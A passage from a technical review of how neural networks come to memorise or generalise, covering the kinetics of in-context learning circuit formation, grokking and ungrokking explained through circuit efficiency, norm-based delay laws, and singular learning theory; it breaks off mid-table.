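*Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) goes further and gives equations for the interacting quantities. In its task, a network sees $N$ items, each joined to a label of $+1$ or $-1$, and then one of the same items without its label. Because each item is already joined to its label, the network needs no previous-token head, and one layer of attention is enough.

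They reduced the attention head to two numbers. The first, $\beta$, measures how sharply the head attends to the matching item, and the second, $w$, measures how strongly it passes on the label it finds there. Early in training these follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}.$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on how much another part of the network has memorised. The larger $w$ is, the faster $\beta$ grows, and the reverse also holds. Both are slow at first because of the division by $N$, which appears because the head begins by spreading its attention over all $N$ items. If memorisation plays no part, the mechanism forms after a time

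$$t_{\text{ICL}} \approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\;e^{-\beta_0},$$

where $\beta_0$ is the small starting value of $\beta$ and ICL stands for in-context learning. Nguyen and Reddy checked this in the original transformer, training about 100 networks at each context length, and the median formation time did grow in proportion to $N$. It did so in a two-layer transformer as well.

Muşat and colleagues derived a square law for induction heads, but they studied a different task, so their law does not conflict with this result. In their task, the circuit must first attach each token to the one before it, and that step may account for the extra factor. Forecasting how formation time depends on context length evidently requires specifying how many attention steps the mechanism needs.

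This model isn't exactly a product, because $w$ starts to grow even when $\beta$ is zero. In a random context, one label usually outnumbers the other, and the correct answer is slightly more likely to be the common one. Copying an average of all the labels therefore helps a little, even before the head can find the right item. Nguyen and Reddy removed this advantage by giving every context exactly $N/2$ of each label. Near the start, the gain from the attention head is then proportional to $w(e^{\beta}-1)$, or roughly $w\beta$, so neither $w$ nor $\beta$ helps while the other is zero. From some starting points, both now drift negative and the network gets stuck, and far fewer runs learned to use the context. A small benefit from partial progress can therefore determine whether a mechanism forms, as well as when.

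### Formation as a random escape

In all of these models, the starting weights and the data's overall statistics largely determine when a mechanism forms. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, proposes instead that formation is a rare chance event, like nucleation. Water cooled below its freezing point can stay liquid until enough molecules happen to line up into a crystal that can grow.

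The account makes three assumptions. Random variation between batches must shake the weights around thoroughly enough during the plateau for the mathematics of random escapes to apply, which Dong acknowledges nobody has proved for transformers. All the missing parts of the circuit must fall into place in the same attempt, and an attempt that gets only some of them right leaves nothing behind. Finally, the parts must align independently. If each does so with probability $e^{-q}$ per attempt, then all $k$ do so with probability $e^{-qk}$. Written with slightly different symbols from the preprint's, the rate of formation is

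$$J = H\,\nu\,\sigma(c)\,e^{-qk} - D.$$

$H$ is the number of places where the circuit could form, such as free attention heads, and $\nu$ is how often attempts occur. The drive $\sigma(c)$ depends on the share $c$ of the training data that rewards the circuit, and $D$ is the rate at which partly or fully formed circuits fall apart.

The most direct test measures how much waiting times vary between runs. Dong trained small transformers on an artificial task with 60 seeds per setting. In easy settings, the formation times differed by about 7%. In the hardest, they were close to exponentially distributed. An exponentially distributed wait is memoryless, so a run that has gone 10,000 steps without forming the mechanism has the same expected remaining wait as a run that has just begun.

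A second experiment used a version of sparse parity, where partial knowledge is useless. Dong built part of the circuit first and then timed how long the rest took to form. With three parts missing, circuits of three, four and five parts took a median of 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps, respectively. So the wait seems to depend on how many parts are missing, not on the size of the whole circuit. But the uncertainty is large, since a true median from 1,275 to 8,050 steps would be consistent with all three results.

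In the Pythia language models, Dong removed one necessary part from a finished circuit in each of 32 cases. The capability fell to a median of 17% of its former level, while removing an unrelated head had no effect. Dong takes this as evidence for the nucleation account, but it shows only that the finished circuit needs all its parts, since a product $ab$ that grew smoothly would also drop to zero when $a$ is removed.

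### Growth or chance

Several other findings fit both accounts equally well. Both predict longer waits for circuits with more parts. Both can also explain why a capability may never appear when the data reward it too rarely. In continued training of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, Dong found that induction failed to form in all 12 runs where repeated passages made up 26% of the mix or less, and formed in four of five runs at 28%. A steady pull towards zero of strength $\lambda$ on each weight turns the product equation into

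$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s - \lambda - u),$$

which has a threshold too, because $u$ can grow only if $s$ exceeds $\lambda$.

A wide spread of formation times across seeds doesn't show where the randomness comes from, because a seed normally fixes both the initial weights and the order of the data. Nguyen and Reddy get a long tail of late runs from the initial weights alone, because the formation time depends exponentially on $\beta_0$. Starting at $-0.2$ instead of $0.2$ makes formation take about 50% longer. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, report that capabilities such as pattern completion arise at random points in training, earlier on average in larger models, and coincide with the abrupt learning of particular attention patterns. That finding alone doesn't identify the source of the randomness either.

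The informative experiment would vary the initial weights and the data order separately. If the mechanism grows from small weights, runs with the same initial weights but different data orders should form it at nearly the same time. If formation is a memoryless escape, their formation times should vary about as much as those of runs that differ in both. One could also save a checkpoint late in the plateau and restart it many times with new data orders. Under growth, the copies should form the mechanism soon and at nearly the same time, because growth would already be well advanced. Under memoryless escape, the average time remaining should be the same as at the start of the plateau.

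Existing measurements of induction heads fit growth better than a memoryless wait. A memoryless wait has a standard deviation about equal to its mean. In Aoyama and colleagues' small language models, the standard deviation was at most about 16% of the mean. Each of the six settings had only three seeds, but spreads this narrow in all six would be very unlikely if the wait were memoryless.

Dong's own forecasting result supports the same conclusion. Across five Pythia models, induction heads took about 1.24 times as many steps as previous-token heads to reach a score of 0.5. With that ratio fixed, the timing of the previous-token head predicted the timing of the induction head in six further models with a median error of 5%, although five of the six were Pythia variants trained on deduplicated data. This is a rare example of a forecast made from a constant fixed in advance, and it would matter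 whichever account is right. But two independent memoryless waits would not keep such a steady ratio. Dong answers that whatever slows one stage of a run also slows the next, and in runs from scratch the lengths of successive stages had a correlation of 0.89.

The preprint's estimate of $q$ for real models is also small, about 0.23, so each extra part lengthens the wait by only about a quarter. Dong concludes that real circuits form mostly through steps that each bring some benefit, with a small joint step at the end. If so, the two accounts predict nearly the same thing for induction heads. Random escape is best supported in Dong's artificial tasks where partial progress is worthless. It is still unknown whether partial progress is also worthless for any important circuit in a language model.

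Even in parity tasks, the noise may not always matter. Barak and colleagues found steady hidden progress on these tasks, and Dong suggests that batch size explains the difference. Large batches let the network follow the weak signal in the gradient at every step, whereas random variation in small batches obscures it.

Varying the number of heads could also help distinguish a race between heads from nucleation. Extra heads speed up learning in the single-head comparison by Singh and colleagues and in the artificial tasks of Baherwani and colleagues. In a race between heads with different starting points, each added head should help less than the one before. Under the nucleation law, the rate is proportional to the number of free heads, so doubling them should halve the wait. Dong measured an effect slightly stronger than proportional in the settings where waits were memoryless, and almost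 no effect in the easier settings.

### The faster mechanism can win

A network often has more than one way to lower the same loss, and whichever forms first leaves less loss for the other to remove. A mechanism can lose simply because it is slow. (Slow learning of the general rule is also one ingredient in explanations of grokking.)

Nguyen and Reddy worked this out for their label task. The training set contained $K$ items with fixed labels, so the network could either memorise all the labels or look up the answer in the context. As $K$ increased, the network switched sharply from memorising to using the context, at about 10,000 items when $N$ was 100. The memorising component, trained alone, could learn a dataset of that size almost perfectly, so a lack of capacity does not explain the switch. But it took longer to learn as $K$ grew.

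Memorisation competes with the attention head by lowering $c_1$, the average probability that the memorising component assigns to the wrong label. As $c_1$ falls, the head learns more slowly. If memorisation finishes first, $c_1$ reaches zero and the head never forms. The total learning signal available to the head is therefore limited to $I_K = 2\int_0^{\infty} c_1\,dt$, and the head forms only if $t_{\text{ICL}} < I_K$.

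To turn this into a prediction, Nguyen and Reddy trained the memorising component separately and found that $I_K$ grows roughly as $K^{0.7}$. Since $t_{\text{ICL}}$ is proportional to $N$, the two times are equal at a critical dataset size

$$K^* \propto N^{1/0.7} \approx N^{1.43}.$$

Both scaling predictions held when the full transformer was trained at a range of context lengths. Formation time doubles when the context doubles. The number of items at which the network stops memorising scaled with context length to the power of 1.41, so doubling the context should raise that number by a factor of about 2.7. The agreement on the exponent is especially convincing because the prediction came from a network with no attention head. It is evidence that learning speed, rather than the complexity of the two solutions, is the explanation in this task.

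The theory also explains why individual runs can have different outcomes. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks with $K$ close to the critical value. Most either formed the mechanism fairly early or never formed it, with few in between, because the remaining loss drives its formation more weakly as the network memorises more. Near such a threshold, the best available prediction is the probability that the mechanism will form. The network can never finish memorising some datasets, such as those with many extremely rare items. In the model, $c_1$ then never falls fast enough to stop the head, so the in-context mechanism always forms eventually.

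Dong came across a case where the faster solution was the wrong one. In one artificial task, certain tokens $x_t$ were the sum of the $k$ tokens before them, modulo 64. When two such tokens came in a row, subtracting one sum from the other gave a shortcut,

$$x_t = 2x_{t-1} - x_{t-k-1} \pmod{64},$$

that needs only two earlier tokens however large $k$ is. With $k = 2$ the network learned the true sum. From $k = 3$ upwards it learned the shortcut, and its accuracy was close to chance wherever the shortcut gave a wrong answer. Formation times stopped rising with $k$, since every network was now learning the same two-token rule. Dong had been using these runs to measure the cost of each extra part and had to withdraw that estimate. Anyone who times the formation of a mechanism needs to check that it is the intended one.

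Mechanisms can also compete for components. When Dong trained a Pythia model on plain text before adding repeated passages, the delay before induction formed rose from about 500 steps to 1,100. After 3,600 steps of plain text, induction did not form within the next 4,400 steps. Resetting only the query and key weights, which determine where heads attend, allowed induction to form in all six runs, while resetting the weights that determine what heads copy did so in none. The model was apparently already using the heads for other tasks. None of this was visible in the validation loss, which fell smoothly throughout.

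### Mechanisms that form and then fade

A mechanism that dominates early in training may not last. In 2023, Aaditya Singh and colleagues found that transformers can learn to use the context and then lose the ability if training goes on long enough. Nguyen and Reddy reproduced this by applying much stronger weight decay to the attention head than to the memorising component.

Once the head works, little loss remains and memorisation slows to a crawl, but it doesn't stop. The strength of the head's output then follows

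$$\frac{dw}{dt} = c_3 e^{-w} - \lambda w,$$

where $\lambda$ is the decay on $w$, and $c_3$ starts near 1 and shrinks as the network memorises. The first term is what the loss still gains from a larger $w$, and the second is the pull of weight decay. With $\lambda = 0.001$ they balance at $w \approx 5.2$ when $c_3$ is 1, but at only 0.57 when $c_3$ has fallen to 0.001. By then the head contributes little and in-context learning fades. Without the decay term, $w$ would keep growing slowly and the mechanism would persist. Nguyen and Reddy caution that in larger models it is hard to tell how a single decay setting affects each sub-circuit.

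Their theory treats memorising and looking up as independent processes that interact only through the loss. This was a good approximation in their one-layer network, but it isn't always true. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found that the strategy that eventually replaced in-context learning was a hybrid, which relied on memorised labels but also needed the correct label to appear somewhere in the context. The hybrid shared sub-circuits with in-context learning, which could not emerge quickly in their setup unless the hybrid was slowly developing at the same time. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". When competing strategies share sub-circuits, measuring how fast each one learns alone is not enough to predict which will prevail, and slowing one down could delay both.

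## Parameter cost and the switch from memorising to generalising

Learning speed can explain why a network memorises before it generalises, but not why it later gives up a memorised solution that already fits every training example. The best-developed explanation for this switch is parameter cost. Weight decay penalises large weights, and with enough training data the general rule fits the data equally well with smaller ones. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, developed this idea into a theory and used it to predict two behaviours that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported.

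### Efficiency

Training with weight decay minimises a sum of two terms:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{data}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{data}}$ is the ordinary loss on the training examples and $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the parameter norm. Suppose a network that adds modulo 113 gets every training example right, giving the correct answer a logit that exceeds each of the 112 others by $m$. Its loss is $\ln(1 + 112e^{-m})$, which is about 0.005 when $m$ is 10 and 0.0007 when $m$ is 12. Larger logits keep lowering the loss, but they need larger weights, which raise the penalty. Training settles where the two effects balance.

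A circuit's efficiency is how large a logit it produces for a given parameter norm. If two circuits both fit the training data, the network can keep its training predictions the same and still lower the penalty, by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other. Varma and colleagues argue that three conditions together are enough for grokking:

- The network can form both a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, and either would fit the training data.
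- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
- The generalising circuit forms more slowly.

They checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, where training changed only the strength of each table. Each strength was a product of two numbers, so it grew slowly at first and then faster. The generalising table needed half as much parameter norm as the memorising one, but one of its numbers started at 0.005 instead of 1. Its strength began to grow appreciably only around step 2,500, and test loss fell late, as in grokking. When the generalising table needed twice as much norm as the memorising one, test loss never fell. When both tables could grow equally fast, test loss fell immediately. The researchers built the three conditions into the simulation, so the results show that these conditions are sufficient for grokking, but not that real networks meet them.

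The less efficient circuit need not disappear. Suppose that multiplying a circuit's weights by $c$ multiplies its logits by $c^d$, so that contributing a logit of $z$ takes a norm of $Pz^{1/d}$. If $d$ is below 2, the cheapest way to reach a given total uses both circuits, in the ratio

$$\frac{z_{\text{gen}}}{z_{\text{mem}}} = \left(\frac{P_{\text{mem}}}{P_{\text{gen}}}\right)^{2d/(2-d)}.$$

The simulation used $d = 1.2$ and $P_{\text{mem}} = 2P_{\text{gen}}$, so the generalising contribution was eight times the memorising one. If $d$ is above 2, using a single circuit is optimal. The theory does not determine which case applies to a real network.

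### The critical dataset size

A general rule should be more efficient than memorising because the weight norm it needs doesn't grow with the number of training examples $D$. When an example is added to the training set, a network that has learned the rule already gets it right, so its weights don't need to change. A network that has memorised will usually get the new example wrong and must increase its weight norm to correct it, so the norm needed for memorising rises with $D$.

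For a handful of examples, memorising should be cheaper. Suppose that, for logits of a certain size, the general rule needs a squared norm of 900 and each memorised example adds 1. With 500 examples, memorising costs 500 and the rule costs 900. With 3,000 examples, memorising costs more than three times as much as the rule. The costs are equal at 900 examples, which is the critical dataset size. More generally, it is the $D_{\text{crit}}$ at which

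$$P_{\text{mem}}(D_{\text{crit}}) = P_{\text{gen}},$$

where each $P$ is the norm needed to produce the same logits.

The strength of weight decay, $\lambda$, does not appear in this equation. Doubling $\lambda$ doubles the penalty on both circuits without moving the crossing point. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that changing $\lambda$ would not change the critical size, although it might change how long grokking takes. However, stronger decay also makes the final logits smaller, so the prediction holds only if the ratio of the two penalties is the same at every logit size. This is true if both circuits' parameter norms grow as the same power of the logit, as they do in the simulation.

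A difference in speed between learning to memorise and learning to generalise can also produce a critical dataset size, as Nguyen and Reddy found in their label task. This explanation and the one based on parameter cost lead to different predictions for a network that has already generalised. If someone removes training examples until the set is well below the critical size, memorising needs a smaller weight norm than generalising, so weight decay should slowly return the network to memorising. Learning speed alone gives no reason for this reversal, because the network has already learned the general rule.

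### Testing the four predictions

Varma and colleagues call this reversal ungrokking. They trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 additions modulo 113, then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. The transition was sharp, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. These results confirmed two of the theory's four predictions. The transition point was also independent of weight decay in most cases on further tasks, including other modular arithmetic.

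Ungrokking resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an ability after training on something new. But here the researchers added no new examples and removed only ones the network could already answer. There seems little reason to expect this result without a theory in which maintaining the general rule incurs a penalty.

Varma and colleagues also predicted that as the dataset grew, memorising would take more parameter norm to produce the same logits, while the general rule would not. To measure memorising, they trained networks on random labels, which leave no rule to learn. To measure the general rule, they used large training sets and kept only networks in which the Fourier circuit accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. The results matched the prediction but varied a lot between seeds, perhaps because different sets of frequencies need different amounts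 of norm. Random labels may also overstate the norm needed to memorise real sums, where $a + b$ and $b + a$ have the same answer and a network can store them as one fact.

The fourth prediction was semi-grokking, in which test accuracy rises late, as in grokking, but stops at a middling level. This should happen if the network settles on a mixture of the two circuits, which are about equally efficient near the critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues trained ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six of the 200 runs clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training, including one that finished with 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One run with 1,532 examples reached about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its parameter norm then dropped suddenly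 and its accuracy rose to 100%, possibly because training had produced a more efficient version of the general rule.

Semi-grokking is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking. The theory allowed either a mixture of mechanisms or only one mechanism, so finding no mixtures would not have contradicted it. Varma and colleagues also expect that many of the partly generalised runs would have generalised fully with more training.

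The experiments also show that the critical size can vary for the same task. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, but networks that had already generalised kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is an oversimplification, because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds. They estimated the critical size from experiments because the theory predicts that a switch exists and which factors don't affect it, but not the number of examples at which it occurs.

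### Grokking without weight decay

The most serious objection is that grokking can occur when nothing penalises large weights. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic with no weight decay. It grokked, and its parameter norm rose during training. They attribute the delay in generalising to the network starting in the lazy regime described earlier, and they could adjust the delay continuously by changing how lazy the network was. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, also observed grokking on addition and subtraction while norms rose steadily.

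Varma and colleagues acknowledged from the start that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking can occur without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent has other tendencies that favour efficient circuits, and that the speed of the switch depends on the sum of these and weight decay. This would explain why grokking gets slower as weight decay gets weaker but does not always stop when it is zero. The suggestion is compatible with a rising total norm, because a more efficient circuit is one that needs a smaller norm to produce the same logits, and the total can rise simply because the logits are growing. But without a way to measure the other tendencies, the extension gives no definite prediction. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that delayed generalisation can occur in a mathematical model without weight decay. Regularisation in that model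 can change the delay or make a given level of test performance unreachable.

These results refute the claim that grokking always requires weight decay, but they don't undermine the ungrokking experiments, which used weight decay and matched the predictions. Another limit of the theory is that in modular arithmetic the network can learn an efficient rule or an inefficient memorised table, with apparently nothing in between, whereas language models combine many circuits that vary widely in efficiency. Efficiency is also harder to define in language models because no circuit predicts every training token correctly, which complicates the later tests in fine-tuned language models.

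### Predicting the delay

The efficiency theory explains which circuit should dominate at the end of training, but not how long the switch takes. Varma and colleagues could not explain, for example, why the delay grows faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks.

A preprint from March 2026 proposes a formula for the delay. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, start from the point where the network has memorised its training set. The gradient of the data loss is then close to zero, so weight decay is the main force left, and each step multiplies the weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If the network generalises once its norm has fallen from $N_{\text{mem}}$ to $N_{\text{post}}$, the delay is

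$$T \approx \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{N_{\text{mem}}}{N_{\text{post}}} = \frac{1}{2\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{N_{\text{mem}}^2}{N_{\text{post}}^2}.$$

Their theorem fixes the delay only up to a constant factor. They tested it on one-layer transformers learning addition with several moduli, with $\eta\lambda = 0.001$ and seven seeds for each modulus:

| Modulus | Squared norm when memorised | Squared norm after generalising | Predicted delay (steps) | Measured delay (steps) |
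|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 5,366 | 188 | 1,679 | 2,086 |
| 97 | 4,297 | 307 | 1,322 | 950 |
| 127 | 3,207 | 428 | 1,004 | 585 |

For a modulus of 97, the squared norm fell by a factor of 14. The natural logarithm of 14 is 2.64, and dividing that by 0.002 gives a predicted delay of about 1,320 steps. The formula correctly predicts shorter delays for larger moduli, but it underestimates the change. Across the table, the measured delay fell by a factor of 3.6 and the predicted delay by a factor of only 1.7. The predictions also use the norm of the finished network, so they can only be calculated after training.

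According to the preprint, these figures use a shrinkage rate fitted to the squared norm, about 0.0014 per step, but they match 0.002, the rate for pure decay. With the fitted rate, every predicted delay would be roughly 40% longer.

The formula predicted the delay well when weight decay varied from 0.1 to 1 at a fixed learning rate. Pure decay predicts that the delay, adjusted for $\lambda$ and the norm ratio, will be a constant 500, and the measured averages ranged from 434 to 625. At a decay of 0.01, no network generalised within 15,000 steps, which is unsurprising because the formula would give a delay of about 100,000 steps if the norm ratios were similar. At a decay of 5, none generalised either, apparently because such strong decay kept them from memorising.

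The prediction did much worse when they varied the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 20 should lengthen the delay about 20 times if the norms stay the same, but the average time to generalise rose by a factor of roughly 120, from 840 steps to about 100,000. In the preprint, they count this as confirmation because a straight line fits the data with an $R^2$ of 0.92, but the line doesn't pass near the origin, as it would if the relationship were proportional.

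A true forecast requires estimating the final norm before the network generalises. Truong and colleagues did this by fitting a curve to the norm over the 50 to 100 steps after memorisation and extrapolating it. Across 60 seeds, the forecasts had a mean error of 34.6%, and 57 of the 60 overestimated the delay. All 60 runs used the same modulus, learning rate and weight decay. At that setting, the delay varies by about 19% between seeds, so guessing the average delay from a few earlier runs would give an error of only about 15%. A formula is more useful for settings nobody has tried, but the 60 runs don't test that.

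The dependence on $\eta\lambda$ has better support than the full formula, because other researchers have derived it independently. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, studied changes to the weights that leave every training prediction the same but alter predictions on new examples. Weight decay is the only force acting on these directions, so they shrink slowly after the training loss has settled. For gradient descent with momentum $\beta$ (which carries part of each update into the next), the delay is approximately

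$$T \approx \frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{g_0}{\varepsilon},$$

where $g_0$ is the initial size of the weights in those directions and $\varepsilon$ is how small they must become. With a momentum of 0.9, the delay is a tenth of what it would be without momentum, provided that the penalty is part of the loss, as in Kim's model.

In Kim's modular-addition experiment, the delay followed the predicted scaling almost exactly, with a slope of 1.01 on logarithmic axes (1 would be perfect proportionality). *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) cites a related proof for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on its weights. Kim notes that the slow timescale was already known. The main addition is identifying which part of the weights matters, since the total norm measures that part only roughly. Kim's theory is exact only for models that are linear in their weights. It does not explain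 how new features form, why accuracy jumps, or how grokking happens without weight decay.

### Holding the norm fixed

These formulas assume that the network can't generalise until its weights shrink. But generalising could also cause the weight norm to fall. In the efficiency theory, for example, the norm falls partly because a circuit that needs a smaller norm to produce the same outputs takes over. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) raised this question of cause and effect in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*

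Measurements of ordinary training runs don't settle whether networks generalise when their norm reaches a threshold. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) found that networks with different activation functions generalised at nearly the same norm, even when they took very different times to reach it, and interpreted this as a threshold. But in *Deep Grokking* (2024), networks of the same depth trained on different amounts of data generalised differently even though their norm curves largely overlapped.

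*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a second preprint from the group behind the March formula, reports an experiment that controls the norm directly. The researchers trained two-layer networks on modular addition, first letting them train freely and recording the norm when test accuracy reached 90%. For a modulus of 59, this critical norm was about 54.6, and it varied by only 1 to 2% as the amount of training data changed.

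They then trained matched copies with the same initial weights and data. After memorisation, they multiplied all the weights by a single factor at every step to hold the total norm at a chosen multiple of the critical value. This kept the total fixed but let training redistribute it between layers. Each entry below is the median time to generalise, in steps, over 16 seeds:

| Norm held at (multiple of critical value) | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
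|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalised at every norm in the table, so the critical norm is not a threshold they have to cross. It is the value the norm happens to have reached when a freely trained network generalises. But the higher norms caused much longer delays. With the norm held at $\rho$ times the critical value, the time to generalise followed

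$$T \propto e^{\alpha\rho}, \qquad \alpha \approx 7.5.$$

A single value of $\alpha$, about 7.5, fitted four moduli from 41 to 71 for $\rho$ between 0.85 and 1.15. At that value, raising the norm from 1.0 to 1.2 times the critical value multiplies the delay by $e^{7.5 \times 0.2} = e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, so a delay of 4,000 steps becomes about 18,000. This example is slightly outside the fitted range, but a finer sweep at modulus 59 found nearly the same exponent, 7.64, for $\rho$ up to 1.25. At $\rho = 1.30$ the delay was about 30% shorter than the exponential predicts, so the law should not be extended to much higher norms.

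The experiment also shows that stopping training too early can make late generalisation look like a failure to generalise. At a learning rate of 0.001, none of the networks whose norm was held at 1.30 had generalised by step 20,000, but most had by step 30,000. Truong and colleagues had earlier concluded that a high norm prevents grokking.

Two controls support a causal effect of the norm on the delay. In the first, networks held at exactly the critical norm took about as long as free ones, which suggests that rescaling the weights at every step did not itself disrupt training. In the second, the researchers rescaled the weights once, by factors from 0.70 to 1.30, and then let training continue freely. The norm drifted back, and the delay stayed within about 15% of normal. Holding the norm throughout training changed the delay by a factor of 7.3 over the narrower range from 0.90 to 1.15.

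A third control is less convincing. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that holding the norm low speeds up grokking no more than stronger weight decay does. They argue that the delays at high norms are different because no amount of weight decay produces such norms. But their comparison covered only decay strengths from 1 to 8, and elsewhere they report that networks with a decay of 0.3 generalise at a norm of about 63, 1.15 times the critical value. Weaker decay can therefore produce at least some of these high norms, so the delays may partly result from weak regularisation.

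The results are compatible with the efficiency theory. At a fixed norm, a network can still lower its loss by shifting weight from the memorising circuit to the generalising one, so generalisation doesn't require the total norm to fall. The direction of the effect also makes sense, because a larger norm gives larger logits and leaves less training loss, so shifting weight lowers the loss by less. But nobody has derived the exponent of 7.5 from this or any other argument. Both preprints come from one group based mainly in Hanoi, and no other group appears to have repeated the experiment with a fixed norm.

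### When the norm matters

Lyle and colleagues argue that the effective learning rate (the size of each update relative to the size of the weights) drives grokking, rather than the weight norm itself. A smaller norm makes each update relatively larger, so weight decay would speed up grokking even if small weights had no other benefit. In their experiments, periodically restoring the weights to their original norm produced fast generalisation across seeds, and the learning rate had a stronger effect than weight decay.

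Smaller relative updates don't seem to fully explain the results with a fixed norm. Raising the norm from 0.85 to 1.30 times its critical value reduces the relative size of an update by about a third, but it lengthened the delay by a factor of 19. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the delay only by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2. The norm must have affected training in some other way in that network.

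The disagreement may be due to architecture. Many networks use LayerNorm, which rescales the activations to a standard size. If a layer's output is rescaled immediately afterwards, doubling the layer's weights doesn't change what the network computes, so their norm can matter only through the effective learning rate. Truong and colleagues tested a one-layer attention model with LayerNorm and found that the total norm at generalisation was no longer consistent. Only the norm of the final matrix, which still controls the size of the logits, stayed nearly constant. Holding any one group of weights at a high norm at most doubled the delay.

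Removing LayerNorm brought back the exponential, with an exponent of about 15. Holding the norm at 1.2 rather than 1.0 times the critical value then lengthened the delay from about 6,600 steps to 100,000, a factor of 15 instead of 4.5. An exponent measured on one architecture therefore can't be used for another. The law is least likely to apply to language models, which generally use LayerNorm or something similar.

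Other evidence suggests that the arrangement of the weights matters as well as their total size. As Truong and colleagues note, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) found that a sparse subnetwork, with most connections removed, can generalise faster than a dense network of the same norm. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) produced grokking by penalising properties other than the norm, such as the number of nonzero weights or the rank of the weight matrices (roughly, how many independent patterns they contain). The parameter norm often grew while those networks generalised. A theory based only on parameter norm would not have predicted this, but the result fits the broader idea that training favours whichever solution has the lower penalty, whatever property is penalised.

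## Complexity as a predictor of which solution is learned

Parameter norm is a flawed measure for comparing solutions because it can differ between networks that compute the same function. In a ReLU network, for example, one can double every weight leading into a layer and halve every weight leading out of it without changing the function. Some researchers therefore try to predict which solution a network learns from each solution's complexity, or how much information it takes to specify. They assume that training balances fit against complexity, so the network learns a simple solution when there is little data and a more complex one that fits better when there is more. Singular learning theory derives its measure of complexity from the geometry of the loss, while a more recent account uses the length of a compressed program.

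### Complexity as shrinking volume

Suppose a network is at a minimum of the loss, $w^*$. Some of the surrounding weights are nearly as good, with a loss within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of the minimum. The volume they fill shrinks as the tolerance shrinks. If it shrinks slowly, the weights don't have to be specified very precisely, and in this sense the solution is simple. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turn this idea into a number, $\lambda$, defined by how the volume behaves for very small tolerances:

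$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

Some cases also have a logarithmic factor. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by $2^{\lambda}$, so specifying the weights takes $\lambda$ more bits.

For the loss $L = w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the weights whose loss is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the minimum form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. For $L = w_1^2 w_2^4$, $\lambda$ is only $\tfrac14$. Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 100 shrinks the area by a factor of 100 in the first case but only by about 3 in the second. The second loss has more low-loss weights near its minimum because when either weight is zero, the other can change without raising the loss. Researchers call a minimum with many such directions degenerate.

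In classical statistical models, where different parameters always give different predictions, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, so it is the same for every solution. In neural networks, many changes to the weights don't change the predictions, and $\lambda$ can differ between solutions. $\lambda$ also depends on the data. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, reversible change of variables doesn't affect $\lambda$, so doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves it the same.

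The definition requires choosing how large a neighbourhood counts as "local". *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that enlarging the neighbourhood can lower the coefficient but never raise it, because the larger region may include a more degenerate point.

### The price of complexity

Singular learning theory is about Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities after seeing $n$ samples. The free energy of a region of weight space is the negative logarithm of its total probability, apart from a constant shared by all regions, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe showed that around a minimum

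$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $L$ is the loss per sample. The second term comes from the shrinking volume. After $n$ samples, the learner still gives substantial probability to weights whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum. Their volume is roughly $n^{-\lambda}$, and the negative logarithm of that is $\lambda \ln n$.

For a simple solution A and a more complex solution B that fits better, the log odds in favour of B are

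$$\ln\frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \approx n\,(L_A - L_B) - (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\ln n.$$

The advantage in fit grows in proportion to $n$ and the cost of complexity only with its logarithm, so B eventually wins. Suppose B is better by 0.01 nats per sample and its coefficient is larger by 10:

| Samples | Advantage in fit | Cost of complexity | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
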